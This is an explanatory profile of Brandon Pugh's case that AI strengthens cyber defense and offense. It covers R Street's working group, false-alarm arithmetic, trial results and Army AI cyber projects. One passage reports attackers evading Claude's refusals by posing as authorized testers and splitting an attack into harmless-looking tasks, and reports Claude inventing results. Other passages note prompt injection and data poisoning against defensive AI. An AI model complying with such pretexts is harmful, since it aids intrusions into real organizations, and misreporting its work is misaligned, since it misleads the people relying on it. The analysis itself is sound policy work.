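# Brandon Pugh on AI as a tool for cyber defense and cyber offense

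## Who Brandon Pugh is and what they argue

Brandon Pugh is an American lawyer who has advised the Secretary of the US Army on cyber matters since mid-2025. Before that, Pugh ran cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Pugh mainly argues that artificial intelligence strengthens both cyber offense and cyber defense, and that rules aimed at offense must not keep defenders from using it. Cyber offense means breaking into, spying on or disrupting someone else's computers, while cyber defense means protecting computers, networks and data by preventing, detecting and repairing intrusions.

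The first half of the claim is fairly uncontroversial. Galvin (2026) wrote for the US National Academies, in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that AI will increase cybersecurity risks in the near term but can strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination.

Pugh and Haiman Wong, a fellow at R Street, made their fullest case against broad AI restrictions in the R Street Institute's comments to the White House (2025) on its planned AI strategy. They wrote that adversaries will go on misusing AI whatever restrictions the United States imposes at home, and that overly broad ones could leave the country less secure. Because attackers mostly ignore the law, a broad rule would mainly take tools away from defenders. Pugh and Wong's example is anomaly detection, software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Companies have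 sold such products for years, and many rely on machine learning. A law that kept AI out of power stations and hospitals because it can fail would also remove the software that monitors those places for intruders.

Pugh and Wong do not oppose every rule, and they call guardrails necessary in the same comments. To show that attackers already use AI, they cite a February 2024 report in which OpenAI found that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used its services to translate technical papers and get help with code. But those hackers were customers of an American company, and US rules can apply to it. The premise that attackers will have AI regardless of US rules is therefore weaker for services that US firms host than for models that attackers run on their own machines.

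### From the New Jersey legislature to the Army

Pugh came to the subject through law. According to the R Street Institute's biography, *Brandon Pugh*, Pugh was legislative counsel to the minority party in the New Jersey General Assembly and handled nearly all policy and legislation on cybersecurity, emerging technology and privacy for its 28-member caucus. Pugh has also served in the Army Reserve alongside civilian jobs, first as a paratrooper and international law officer and then as a professor of national security law at the Army's legal school. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that Pugh started at R Street in 2022 and that Pugh's service in the Army's legal corps ended in 2024, but the Army describes the teaching as continuing.

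The R Street Institute, founded in 2012, promotes free markets and "limited, effective government" and places itself on the center-right, according to its own account in AIwire's *R Street Institute Launches Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). R Street's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025), by Wong and Pugh, includes a lighter regulatory burden on industry among the policies that improve security. An institute with those commitments would probably be wary of a broad AI law even if AI were useless to defenders. That doesn't make the argument about defenders wrong, but R Street's support is not much evidence that it is right. Despite R Street's preference for lighter regulation, Pugh has asked Congress to pass a national law on data privacy and security.

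President Trump named Pugh principal cyber advisor on June 16, 2025. Pugh is the third person to hold the post and the first political appointee in it, according to *Army's new cyber advisor sets tone for priorities* (Lacdan, 2025), an article from the Army's news service. His predecessor, Michael Sulmeyer, left to become the Defense Department's first cyber policy chief.

Congress created the job in 2020 and set unusually firm terms for it. The advisor must report directly to the Secretary of the Army, rank at least equal to a three-star general, brief Congress and keep an independent office. The duties listed on the U.S. Army's page for the office include reviewing and certifying the Army's cyber budget, overseeing the purchase of cyber tools, assessing the readiness of cyber forces and looking after the security of information and weapon systems. Army Cyber Command, which has more than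 16,500 soldiers, civilians and contractors, is responsible for running operations. Pugh therefore influences both offense and defense through advice and oversight of spending.

The U.S. Army still lists Pugh in the post, on a page that names Adam Telle as acting secretary. Dan Driscoll, who was secretary when Pugh arrived, still held that office in February 2026, so the listing is more recent than that. Reporting on an event that month, Minton (2026) wrote in *Army's principal cyber advisor recognized with cybersecurity visionary award* that Pugh's office leads cyber and electronic warfare, two of the five investment areas that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has set for the Army.

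### The working group

Much of what Pugh says about AI and defense draws on meetings that R Street's Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group held between autumn 2023 and summer 2024. R Street announced the group on September 28, 2023, according to the news report *R Street Institute announces initiative on 'nexus' between AI and cybersecurity*. AIwire carried the announcement on October 3. R Street planned for the group to run for six months, meeting monthly at first, with written articles, public events and private briefings. Members were to look at uses of AI, existing and proposed rules, and good practice.

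Most of the new AI groups in Washington that year had formed in response to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound on request. R Street's group covered AI of every kind, according to another report of the launch, *New working group to probe AI risks and applications*. The wider scope suited Pugh's case because, as Pugh told the reporter, security products have used older kinds of machine learning for years.

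The R Street Institute's announcement named fifteen members. Three worked for R Street itself: Pugh, Amy Chang and Adam Thierer. Six came from outside as full members:

- Karen Guttieri of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point
- Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group
- Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center
- Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body
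- Jessica Newman of the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley
- Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, of the Center for a New American Security

The other six had advisory status. Three worked in Congress, for Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, Democratic Senator Joe Manchin and the minority side of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The remaining three worked for Google, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the technology firm Shift5. The group was broader than a free-market think tank had to assemble, though some of the people in it worked for companies that sell AI for defense and would lose business under a restrictive law.

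The group met for about nine months. On June 28, 2024, Pugh reported the results in a written statement to the House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI. In the statement, *House AI Task Force Meeting on Privacy, Transparency, and Identity*, Pugh (2024) said that AI already has many uses in cyber defense, that regulation should not unduly limit new ones being developed, and that the security risks are real and deserve a proactive and even-handed response. Obernolte chaired the task force, and Pugh thanked the chairman for his legislative director's participation in the working group.

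These findings add less to Pugh's own opinion than nine months of meetings might suggest. At the launch, before the group had met, Pugh was already saying that policymakers must take account of AI's benefits to cybersecurity and address concerns "in an even-handed manner". Pugh and Chang used the same phrase on October 31, 2023, in the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order*, and the findings repeated it the following June. The sessions seem to have supplied detail for a position that Pugh held from the start. R Street also describes the group's articles as "inspired by discussions" in the sessions, which implies less agreement than a report signed by all fifteen members would, so a member such as the Center for Democracy and Technology may not agree with every line.

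### What Pugh wrote, and with whom

The main documents are short, and Pugh wrote few of them alone. In date order:

- October 31, 2023 (joint): Pugh and Chang on what President Biden's executive order on AI would mean for cybersecurity.
- February 2024 (Pugh alone): a one-sentence emailed comment in *OpenAI, Microsoft warn of state-linked actors' AI use*, urging defenders to use AI and develop it further so as to stay ahead.
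- 2024 (the working group): the R Street Institute's *The Transformative Role of AI in Cybersecurity*, on present uses in defense.
- 2024 (the working group): the R Street Institute's *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance*, on rules, skills and risk tolerance, meaning the level of risk that an organization accepts in return for a benefit.
- 2024, after May (the working group): the R Street Institute's closing article in the series, on security standards and international rules.
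- June 28, 2024 (Pugh alone): Pugh's statement to the House task force.
- January 6, 2025 (joint): Wong and Pugh on priorities for the new administration and Congress.
- March 15, 2025 (joint): Pugh and Wong on the White House's planned AI strategy.

The working group's articles have no byline, so their contents should be attributed to the group, even where they match what Pugh says elsewhere. Other articles in the series cover future defensive uses, security risks to AI systems, and risk tolerance.

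The House statement is the only substantial text on the list that Pugh wrote alone, and it is mostly about data privacy, with two paragraphs on cyber defense. Pugh wrote all the detailed versions of the argument, including its examples and specific requests to government agencies, with Chang or Wong.

The tone also changed. In 2023 Pugh and Chang gave the Biden order a mixed review. They liked its plan to have government departments test AI for finding flaws in federal networks, and the idea of voluntary standards for testing AI systems. They worried about deadlines as short as 90 days and about the use of a Cold War emergency law to make developers share information with the government. In March 2025, writing to the Trump White House, which had just repealed the order, Pugh and Wong called it "heavy-handed" and welcomed the repeal. The core claim stayed the same throughout, but the judgment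 of this order became harsher.

Every item on the list predates Pugh's Army appointment, so none of it covers what AI systems have done in cybersecurity since spring 2025. The R Street Institute has continued its work without Pugh, and its *AI Security* page for 2026 mostly lists analyses by Mark Dalton and Ed Tarnowski.

### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose, for example, that a clerk in a hospital's billing office gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, with an unpaid invoice attached. This is phishing, a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The mail filter is the first defense. Older filters compare each message with known examples of phishing, so they can miss a newly written one. AI filters examine the content and the attachment, and the R Street Institute's working group reported that they can catch messages that match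 no known example. If the filter fails, the clerk may still find the invoice odd and call the supplier.

The clerk opens it. The file takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use, in the hospital's document reader. The maker released a repair for this flaw a month ago and nobody at the hospital has installed it. With the repair in place, the attack would have ended here. (Sometimes the maker doesn't know about the flaw either, and then there is no repair to install.)

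The file uses the flaw to install malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer. This malware records the clerk's password and sends it to a machine the attacker controls. Security software on the clerk's computer may detect the malware by matching it to a list of known examples or, if it is new, by how it behaves. The security software can then cut the computer off from the network, or block the attacker's address, without waiting for a person to decide.

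If it misses, the attacker signs in that night with the clerk's real password, and there may be no harmful file left to find. Most of the hospital's defenses can't distinguish this from the clerk's normal work. Anomaly detection can still catch it, because this clerk has never opened three thousand patient records before, or any at three in the morning. When the attacker starts copying the records out, the last defense is software that detects unusually large transfers leaving the network. Once the data is gone, the hospital can only work out how the attacker got in, close the gap and tell the patients.

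A careful hospital would have rehearsed this attack through red-teaming, an authorized simulated attack meant to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The testers send a fake invoice and follow the same route as the criminal to see which defenses work. The working group noted that some red teams already use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to design such tests, including phishing messages. The testers' message could match the criminal's word for word, and the only difference would be that the hospital gave permission. An AI service that refused to write phishing messages for anyone would therefore block the red team as well as the criminal.

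## How AI helps defenders

The R Street Institute's working group named five kinds of security work that AI had already improved: detecting and responding to threats, managing vulnerabilities, red-teaming, supporting human analysts, and protecting data. The group described what the tools can do but gave no test results.

### Detection and response

In the earlier hospital example, the attacker signs in at night with the billing clerk's real password. The hospital's servers log the account, computer, time and patient file for every action. No single log entry looks wrong, so the detection software adds the entries up and compares the total with the clerk's own history, and perhaps with that of other billing clerks.

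In the simplest version of this comparison, suppose the clerk averages 40 files an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 10. If the account opens 3,000 files in an hour tonight, that is (3,000 − 40) / 10 = 296 standard deviations above normal, while a busy Monday might reach 2 or 3. A real product would combine many such measures into one risk score, and the hospital would set the score that triggers an alert.

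The hospital's next step depends on how far it trusts the score. The working group wrote that AI systems can isolate a device or block an internet address the instant they identify a threat. The hospital might let the software disconnect a billing computer at three in the morning without approval, since that would disrupt little, but it would want a person to decide before disconnecting a computer in intensive care. In the morning an analyst reviews the case, works out whether someone stole the password or the clerk was finishing an audit, and resets the account or lifts the block.

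Older antivirus software relies on signature matching. Researchers take malware already caught, pick out a fingerprint such as a sequence of bytes, and send it to every customer. This method is fast and seldom wrong about malware it covers, but it can't protect the first victim, and an attacker can give the malware a new fingerprint by changing the file slightly. The consulting firm Booz Allen and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which were promoting their own AI alternative, called such defenses "inherently reactive" in NVIDIA's *Detecting the Unknown Using Unsupervised Behavior Models to Expose Malicious Network Activity*.

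Learned detection estimates whether a file that nobody has seen before is harmful. Developers train a model on large collections of harmful and harmless files, and the model then scores a new file by which collection it resembles more. Anomaly detection needs only a record of normal activity, not examples of attacks. But most unusual activity is innocent, and some attacks look normal. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands so that their activity resembles routine work. Even when detection succeeds, according to the same paper, the software often returns thousands of unranked items, leaving analysts unsure what to block.

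### The other four uses

In vulnerability management, the working group credited AI with checking code for flaws, suggesting safer code, and predicting zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The newest general-purpose models are far better at finding flaws than those the group considered. But somebody still has to test each repair and install it without breaking anything. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) counts installing patches among the defensive jobs that are hard to speed up, because they need coordination across teams. AI can also create new flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites some experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work.

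Red teams can also use AI to simulate complicated attacks, such as one on critical infrastructure. In a companion article on future uses, the R Street Institute's group discussed digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems. A power company could run thousands of simulated attacks on a digital twin of its grid without affecting the real one. The group also used the term "red-teaming" for tests in which people attack a language model itself to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

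AI helps analysts mostly by taking over dull work. It can install routine patches, update detection signatures, and search blogs, news stories and research reports for signs of new threats. The group hoped this would ease burnout and the staff shortage.

To show how AI can protect data, the group gave the example of a normally cautious employee who suddenly tries to email large volumes of data out of the company. AI can also strip identifying details from patient records before a hospital shares them with researchers. In the R Street Institute's March 2025 comments, Pugh and Wong added software that scans an organization's files, picks out the sensitive ones and detects when someone has shared them without permission or kept them too long. The working group also listed homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data that stays encrypted. AI can use this method, but it is cryptography,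 so counting it as a benefit of AI is a bit of a stretch.

### "Minutes to milliseconds"

In his joint papers on defense, Pugh writes that AI cuts the time needed to analyze a security incident "from minutes to milliseconds". The phrase goes back to the working group's first article, which the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group* page dates to January 2024. That article described the gain as one that AI "could lead to". A year later, in the R Street Institute's paper for the new administration, Wong and Pugh wrote that AI "has already compressed" analysis time by that much. By March 2025 they were writing that it "can compress" it.

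None of these texts cites a study, product or test to support the figure. The March comments have 44 footnotes, but the nearest one supports a different claim, about hackers' use of AI. The January 2025 paper links to the working group's own articles, which contain no measurement either. The group's companion article, also from January 2024, casts doubt on the figure by describing current defenses as generally limited to functions that "still require human intervention and take more time". A forecast seems to have been restated as fact within a year, with no evidence to justify the change.

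The claim is true if it refers to scoring a single file or log entry, which software could do in milliseconds long before generative AI. But analyzing an incident means working out what happened, how far it spread and what to do about it, and the published times for that work are much longer. Security Affairs' *How AI Aids Incident Response* gives 10 to 20 minutes for a typical investigation, citing Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for the job. In a World Economic Forum report covered in Scoop's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage*, Accenture cut one kind of security analysis from 15 minutes to under one. If Accenture's account of its own work is right, that is a large gain, roughly fifteenfold, but reaching 100 milliseconds would take a 9,000-fold gain.

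The time spent on analysis may also be the wrong measure. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, and saving fifteen minutes of analysis makes little difference if an intruder has gone unnoticed for months.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alerts can be wrong, which makes its speed of little use. In a hypothetical example that is not Pugh's, a company records 10 million events in a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, producing about 10 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones.

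- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 / 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

The detector catches about 10 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Catching every attack would barely help, since it would add only a tenth of an attack to that total. False alarms would fall to the number of real attacks only if the error rate on harmless events dropped from one in a thousand to one in a million.

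If the company automatically blocks on every alert, it cuts off about 1,000 innocent users or machines for each attacker it stops. If people review every alert at ten minutes each, one day's alerts take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The sensible policy is therefore to block automatically only where the score is very high or a mistake would do little harm, and to have people review the rest in order of risk. Raising the threshold means that some real attacks fall below it.

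*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces this arithmetic to earlier work by Axelsson and cites figures from a real security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's network. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, were true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts. In 49% of cases, the detection rule matched what it was written to match, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More accurate matching wouldn't eliminate these alerts, because the rule lacks information about the business. Security teams often respond by adding a permanent exception to the rule, so an attacker whose activity later falls within that exception won't trigger an alert.

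### What trials have measured

The best-designed test so far is Microsoft's test of its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The control group worked without AI and saw the emails in random order. The second group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails the AI considered suspicious first. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that AI had produced it.

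Analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The figure fell to 3.1 when Bono assumed a less accurate AI and a higher share of malicious mail. Both figures are partly calculated, on the assumption that the AI closes every email it classifies as harmless without anyone opening it. In the trial, the analysts went through the whole queue. Skipping the mail classified as harmless accounts for 83% of the gain in both cases.

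The AI made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some mistakes. When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who had its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check what the AI has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. That is reasonable staffing advice, but the AI's verdicts worsened human review most on the error that lets an attacker in. When the AI wrongly flagged a harmless email, analysts who had its verdict made the same mistake 54% of the time, not significantly more than the control group's 48%.

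*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent, a system that investigates by itself, on 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and wrongly passed 85 of the false alarms as real. *SIR-Bench* gives 85–90% as the usual catch rate for experienced analysts, but that range comes from general operating data, not from analysts working the same cases. Real attacks made up 60% of the test, compared with 0.01% of alerts in the operations center above. If the agent did equally well on the 10,000 false alarms in the illustration, it would pass about 2,700 of them as real, or about 280 for every real attack. That would save analysts a lot of work, but it is far from accurate enough for automatic blocking.

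Having people check every alert reduces false alarms, but they also dismiss some real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this trade-off with hypothetical layers of defense. As analysts go from reviewing 12% of alerts to reviewing all of them, the rate of false alarms that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. Detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model assumes that analysts recognize only 90% of real attacks. The exact numbers depend on that assumption, but more review will lower detection whenever reviewers sometimes dismiss real attacks.

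*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month field study of everyday work in the security operations center of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. They built an AI assistant that looks up a suspicious address, finds which computer contacted it and who owns that computer, and drafts a report. Other analysts could use it for the last four months. They reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per case. That saving was measured against the analysts' own estimate of how long the work took by hand, and the study had no control group. Reuse also doesn't prove that the reports were right, though the assistant attached screenshots of its evidence so that analysts could check.

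These gains are real but smaller than "milliseconds" suggests, and they come from narrow tasks. CSIS judged in 2026 that the strongest results for defensive AI were still in controlled or pilot settings. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cybersecurity, so results from different products are hard to compare.

### Attacks on the defender's own AI

In their January 2025 paper, Wong and Pugh acknowledge that AI systems can be exploited, with adversarial attacks and data poisoning among the ways to do it. In an adversarial attack, the intruder disguises the input, for instance by padding malware with code from a harmless program until its score drops below the threshold. Data poisoning means tampering with the data from which the model learns. An anomaly detector that keeps updating its record of normal activity can be poisoned slowly. In the hospital,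 an attacker could start at the clerk's usual 40 files an hour and open 10% more each night. No night would differ much from the one before, and the account would pass 3,000 files an hour after about 46 nights.

Attackers can also exploit language models by hiding instructions in the text the models process. CSIS reports that attackers have already used both poisoned data and these injected prompts against defensive AI, and that the prompts can make a system reveal confidential information or even act against its owner.

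Automatic blocking makes such manipulation more dangerous. An attacker who fakes hostile traffic from the hospital's pharmacy could get the hospital's own software to cut the pharmacy off. Banstola and colleagues guarded against this by letting their assistant read records but not change anything, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but doesn't damage the network. This restriction also means the assistant can't isolate a device or block an address, which is the instant response the working group advertised.

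Old government computers are another obstacle. Wong and Pugh asked the White House, with support from Congress, to modernize them so they can take new security updates and meet standards for responsible AI use. Water and electric utilities have the same problem, and CSIS expects their upgrades to be expensive and sometimes custom-built. Many utilities lack the money and technical staff for new defenses, and lighter AI regulation would not provide either.

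## How attackers use AI, and the military use Pugh favors

Pugh has said much less about attackers than about defenders. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers working for foreign governments had been using OpenAI's services. Pugh said in one emailed sentence, quoted in *OpenAI, Microsoft warn of state-linked actors' AI use*, that the hackers' actions "highlight the need by cyber defenders to leverage AI's existing benefits". He didn't say how much AI had helped the hackers.

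OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) covers five groups that used its models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. They mostly looked up public information, translated documents, fixed errors in code and wrote simple programs. OpenAI judged that its models offered only "limited, incremental" help beyond what ordinary tools could do. Microsoft, which investigated the groups with OpenAI, knew of no significant attack that had used a language model, according to Claims Journal's *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (2024).

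Pugh and Wong were still using this evidence a year later. In the R Street Institute's March 2025 comments, they listed four things hackers had done with generative AI: translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, getting help with code, and researching ways to hide processes (running programs) on a computer. They attributed the list to criminal groups and to state hackers from all four countries, but it repeats, word for word, OpenAI's entry on a single Chinese group, which OpenAI calls Salmon Typhoon. They left out OpenAI's report that three of the other groups had drafted material probably meant for phishing, an omission that makes the threat look smaller. They also left out OpenAI's judgment that the help was limited, which makes the threat look larger.

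Pugh has published very little specifically on phishing or malware. The March comments warn that China could use AI to draw sensitive conclusions from stolen data, such as which Americans might be intelligence assets. But neither the comments nor Pugh's interviews explain why generative AI would make ordinary cybercrime cheaper.

### Cheaper phishing and malware

Criminals who send phishing messages used to have to choose between volume and quality. They could send a crude message to a million people, but a convincing one took research into the victim and fluent writing in the victim's language. Suppose a tailored message takes 20 minutes to produce and one in 200 works. The criminal then spends about 67 hours per victim. If a language model does the research and writing, and the criminal spends ten seconds on each message, that time drops to about 33 minutes, even if the messages are no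 more convincing.

KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, estimates that phishing attacks using AI rose by roughly 86% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The company has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and more AI-written messages don't necessarily mean more victims.

Criminals who couldn't program used to have to get their malware from someone else. A language model can now write and correct much of the code. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that the holders of 560 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware.

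AI also weakens signature matching. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers used to have to rework their malware when a new signature came out, but this may now take them almost no effort. This supports Pugh's case for defensive AI, since defenders who can't rely on signatures need software that recognizes malware by its behavior.

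### From assistant to operator

In September 2025, Pugh sat on a conference panel whose members agreed that adversaries were already using AI to make attacks faster and better. One panelist, Ivan Kalabashkin of Ukraine's security service, said Russia had recently begun using AI to scan for vulnerabilities (Minton, 2025, *Army's principal cyber advisor says cyber key to preparing for future fight*). That same month, Anthropic discovered a more advanced operation on its own service.

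Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. A human operator chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested the code to exploit them. Once an operator approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Operators also decided whether to use the stolen passwords and which data to keep.

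Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms running authorized tests and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

The campaign had limits. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it can see only what people do with Claude.

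Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) saw a deeper problem. In an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn argues that adaptive attacks on a large scale could break defense in depth, the practice of putting several defenses one behind another. Some invented numbers show why scale matters. If a network has five independent layers and each stops 80% of attempts, about one attempt in 3,000 gets through. A human team that can make ten attempts has a 0.3% chance of success, while software that makes 10,000 has a 96% chance. Real layers aren't independent, and 10,000 attempts would set off a lot of alarms. (Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign partly because the activity was so sustained.)

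By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was using this way of working, from state services to lone individuals. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study, as more attackers used Claude inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers scored the accounts on Anthropic's own scale.

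### Claude Mythos and software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw is of little use to an attacker until someone writes an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, which was one of the main reasons Anthropic withheld it from general release.

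Defenders can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do, but they still have to repair them. When Anthropic described the results, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so in the short run a sudden jump in the number of flaws found probably favors whoever can attack first.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models through August 2026, so the attacks described above seem to have come from weaker models.

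Parts of Pugh's account have held up well. State hackers kept using AI, and Pugh and Wong were right that malicious actors could easily exploit the same tools as defenders. But in their examples, attackers use AI for research and translation, and within eight months of the March comments, Anthropic had disclosed a campaign in which AI did most of the hacking. They also didn't foresee how much AI would reduce the skill an attacker needs.

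In March 2025, Pugh and Wong advised the White House to prioritize "evidence-based threats" over "exaggerated fears". Their examples of evidence-based threats were attacks on AI models and data breaches. Nobody could have cited the Chinese campaign then, but AI is improving so quickly that a government that waits for evidence may begin preparing too late.

### Offense by the United States

Pugh has also called for the United States to do more hacking of its own. In the R Street Institute's January 2025 paper, Wong and Pugh wrote that the Defense Department, with agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), "should expand offensive cyber capabilities to improve deterrence and attribution". Around the same time, Pugh told Axios that the new administration needed "stronger deterrence" of state hackers, citing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. In the March comments, Pugh and Wong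 added that the new capabilities should "leverage AI", but wrote that the department "could", rather than "should", expand them. They also dropped attribution as a reason and added "preempting AI-enabled threats", which suggests acting before an attack.

Neither text gives the idea more than a sentence. The argument for deterrence is presumably that a government will hold back if it expects retaliation. This requires the United States to know who attacked it. Access to a rival's networks might help, since American operators could watch attacks being prepared. But AI makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it, and Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. Retaliation is also a poor response to a criminal acting alone.

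After joining the Army, Pugh returned to the subject in several interviews and speeches. In Breaking Defense's *New Army PCA wants more AI-enabled cyber at the edge* (2025), Pugh said the Army was already doing well with AI at the "enterprise level", meaning the service-wide systems that its chief information officer runs. Pugh wanted more of it at the tactical edge, where units operate, often with limited equipment and a poor connection to headquarters. "How do we leverage AI for cyber defense and offense?" Pugh asked. The only example Pugh gave, detecting malicious code, was defensive.

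At a conference that same week, Pugh called AI for cyber defense and offense "a prime application", according to AFCEA's *Warfighters Need AI Combined With Cyber*. Three weeks later Pugh was more tentative, asking how AI could serve defensive operations "and perhaps even offensive cyber operations", as Minton reported. In February 2026 Pugh described cyber as a capability that can be used on its own, for defense or offense, or to support "kinetic effects", meaning physical strikes. Pugh did not name an offensive task for AI in any of these remarks, perhaps because of secrecy, so there is little to evaluate.

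### The April 2026 exercise

Under Pugh, the Army's most detailed public discussion of the subject was about defense. On April 27, 2026, Pugh's office brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the companies represented.

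The Army's AI cyber wargame was set in 2027, during a conflict in the Indo-Pacific. An enemy was using AI to launch waves of cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably too quickly for human defenders to keep up. Pugh said in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* that the Army was "fantastic" at using AI to detect intrusions and now needed agents that could also respond to them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that telling people to "patch faster" was no longer realistic.

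Officials stressed that they wanted to learn how AI could secure the Army's networks, not how to use it offensively, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). However, participants did discuss ways to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. Much of the conversation was about newer models' ability to find flaws, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview earlier that month. Pugh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Mythos. His main concern was buying tools quickly: "We need these capabilities now and we don't need to start from scratch."

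Each executive in the exercise offered suggestions and officers asked questions, but nobody simulated the attacks in detail or tested whether any product would work. Several of the companies sell the kind of tool the Army was asking about. Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product, and the Army planned to try some existing tools with two cyber defense units.

Pugh seems to have become less strict about human control. In August 2025 Pugh said, as a personal opinion, that AI shouldn't replace people yet and that "a human should be the actual decision maker". In April 2026 Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, because in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". The question is reasonable for defense, where waiting for approval can let an intruder through. But wartime is also when an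 enemy has the most to gain by tricking automated defenses into cutting off the Army's own systems.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by August 2026 Pugh was seeking dedicated funding for AI in cyber work across the Army and wanted monthly progress reports. According to AFCEA (2026), his plans included letting Panoptic Junction, an existing system that identifies threats, act on what it finds, and having AI agents assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors.

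In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, from more than 100 submissions, for Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot. The project is meant to produce AI agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act against threats faster than a person could. In a statement in Harper (2026), *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, Pugh said the Army would use agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Pugh probably meant disrupting intruders on the Army's own networks, since the project belongs to a cyber defense program, though "disruption" could also mean offense.

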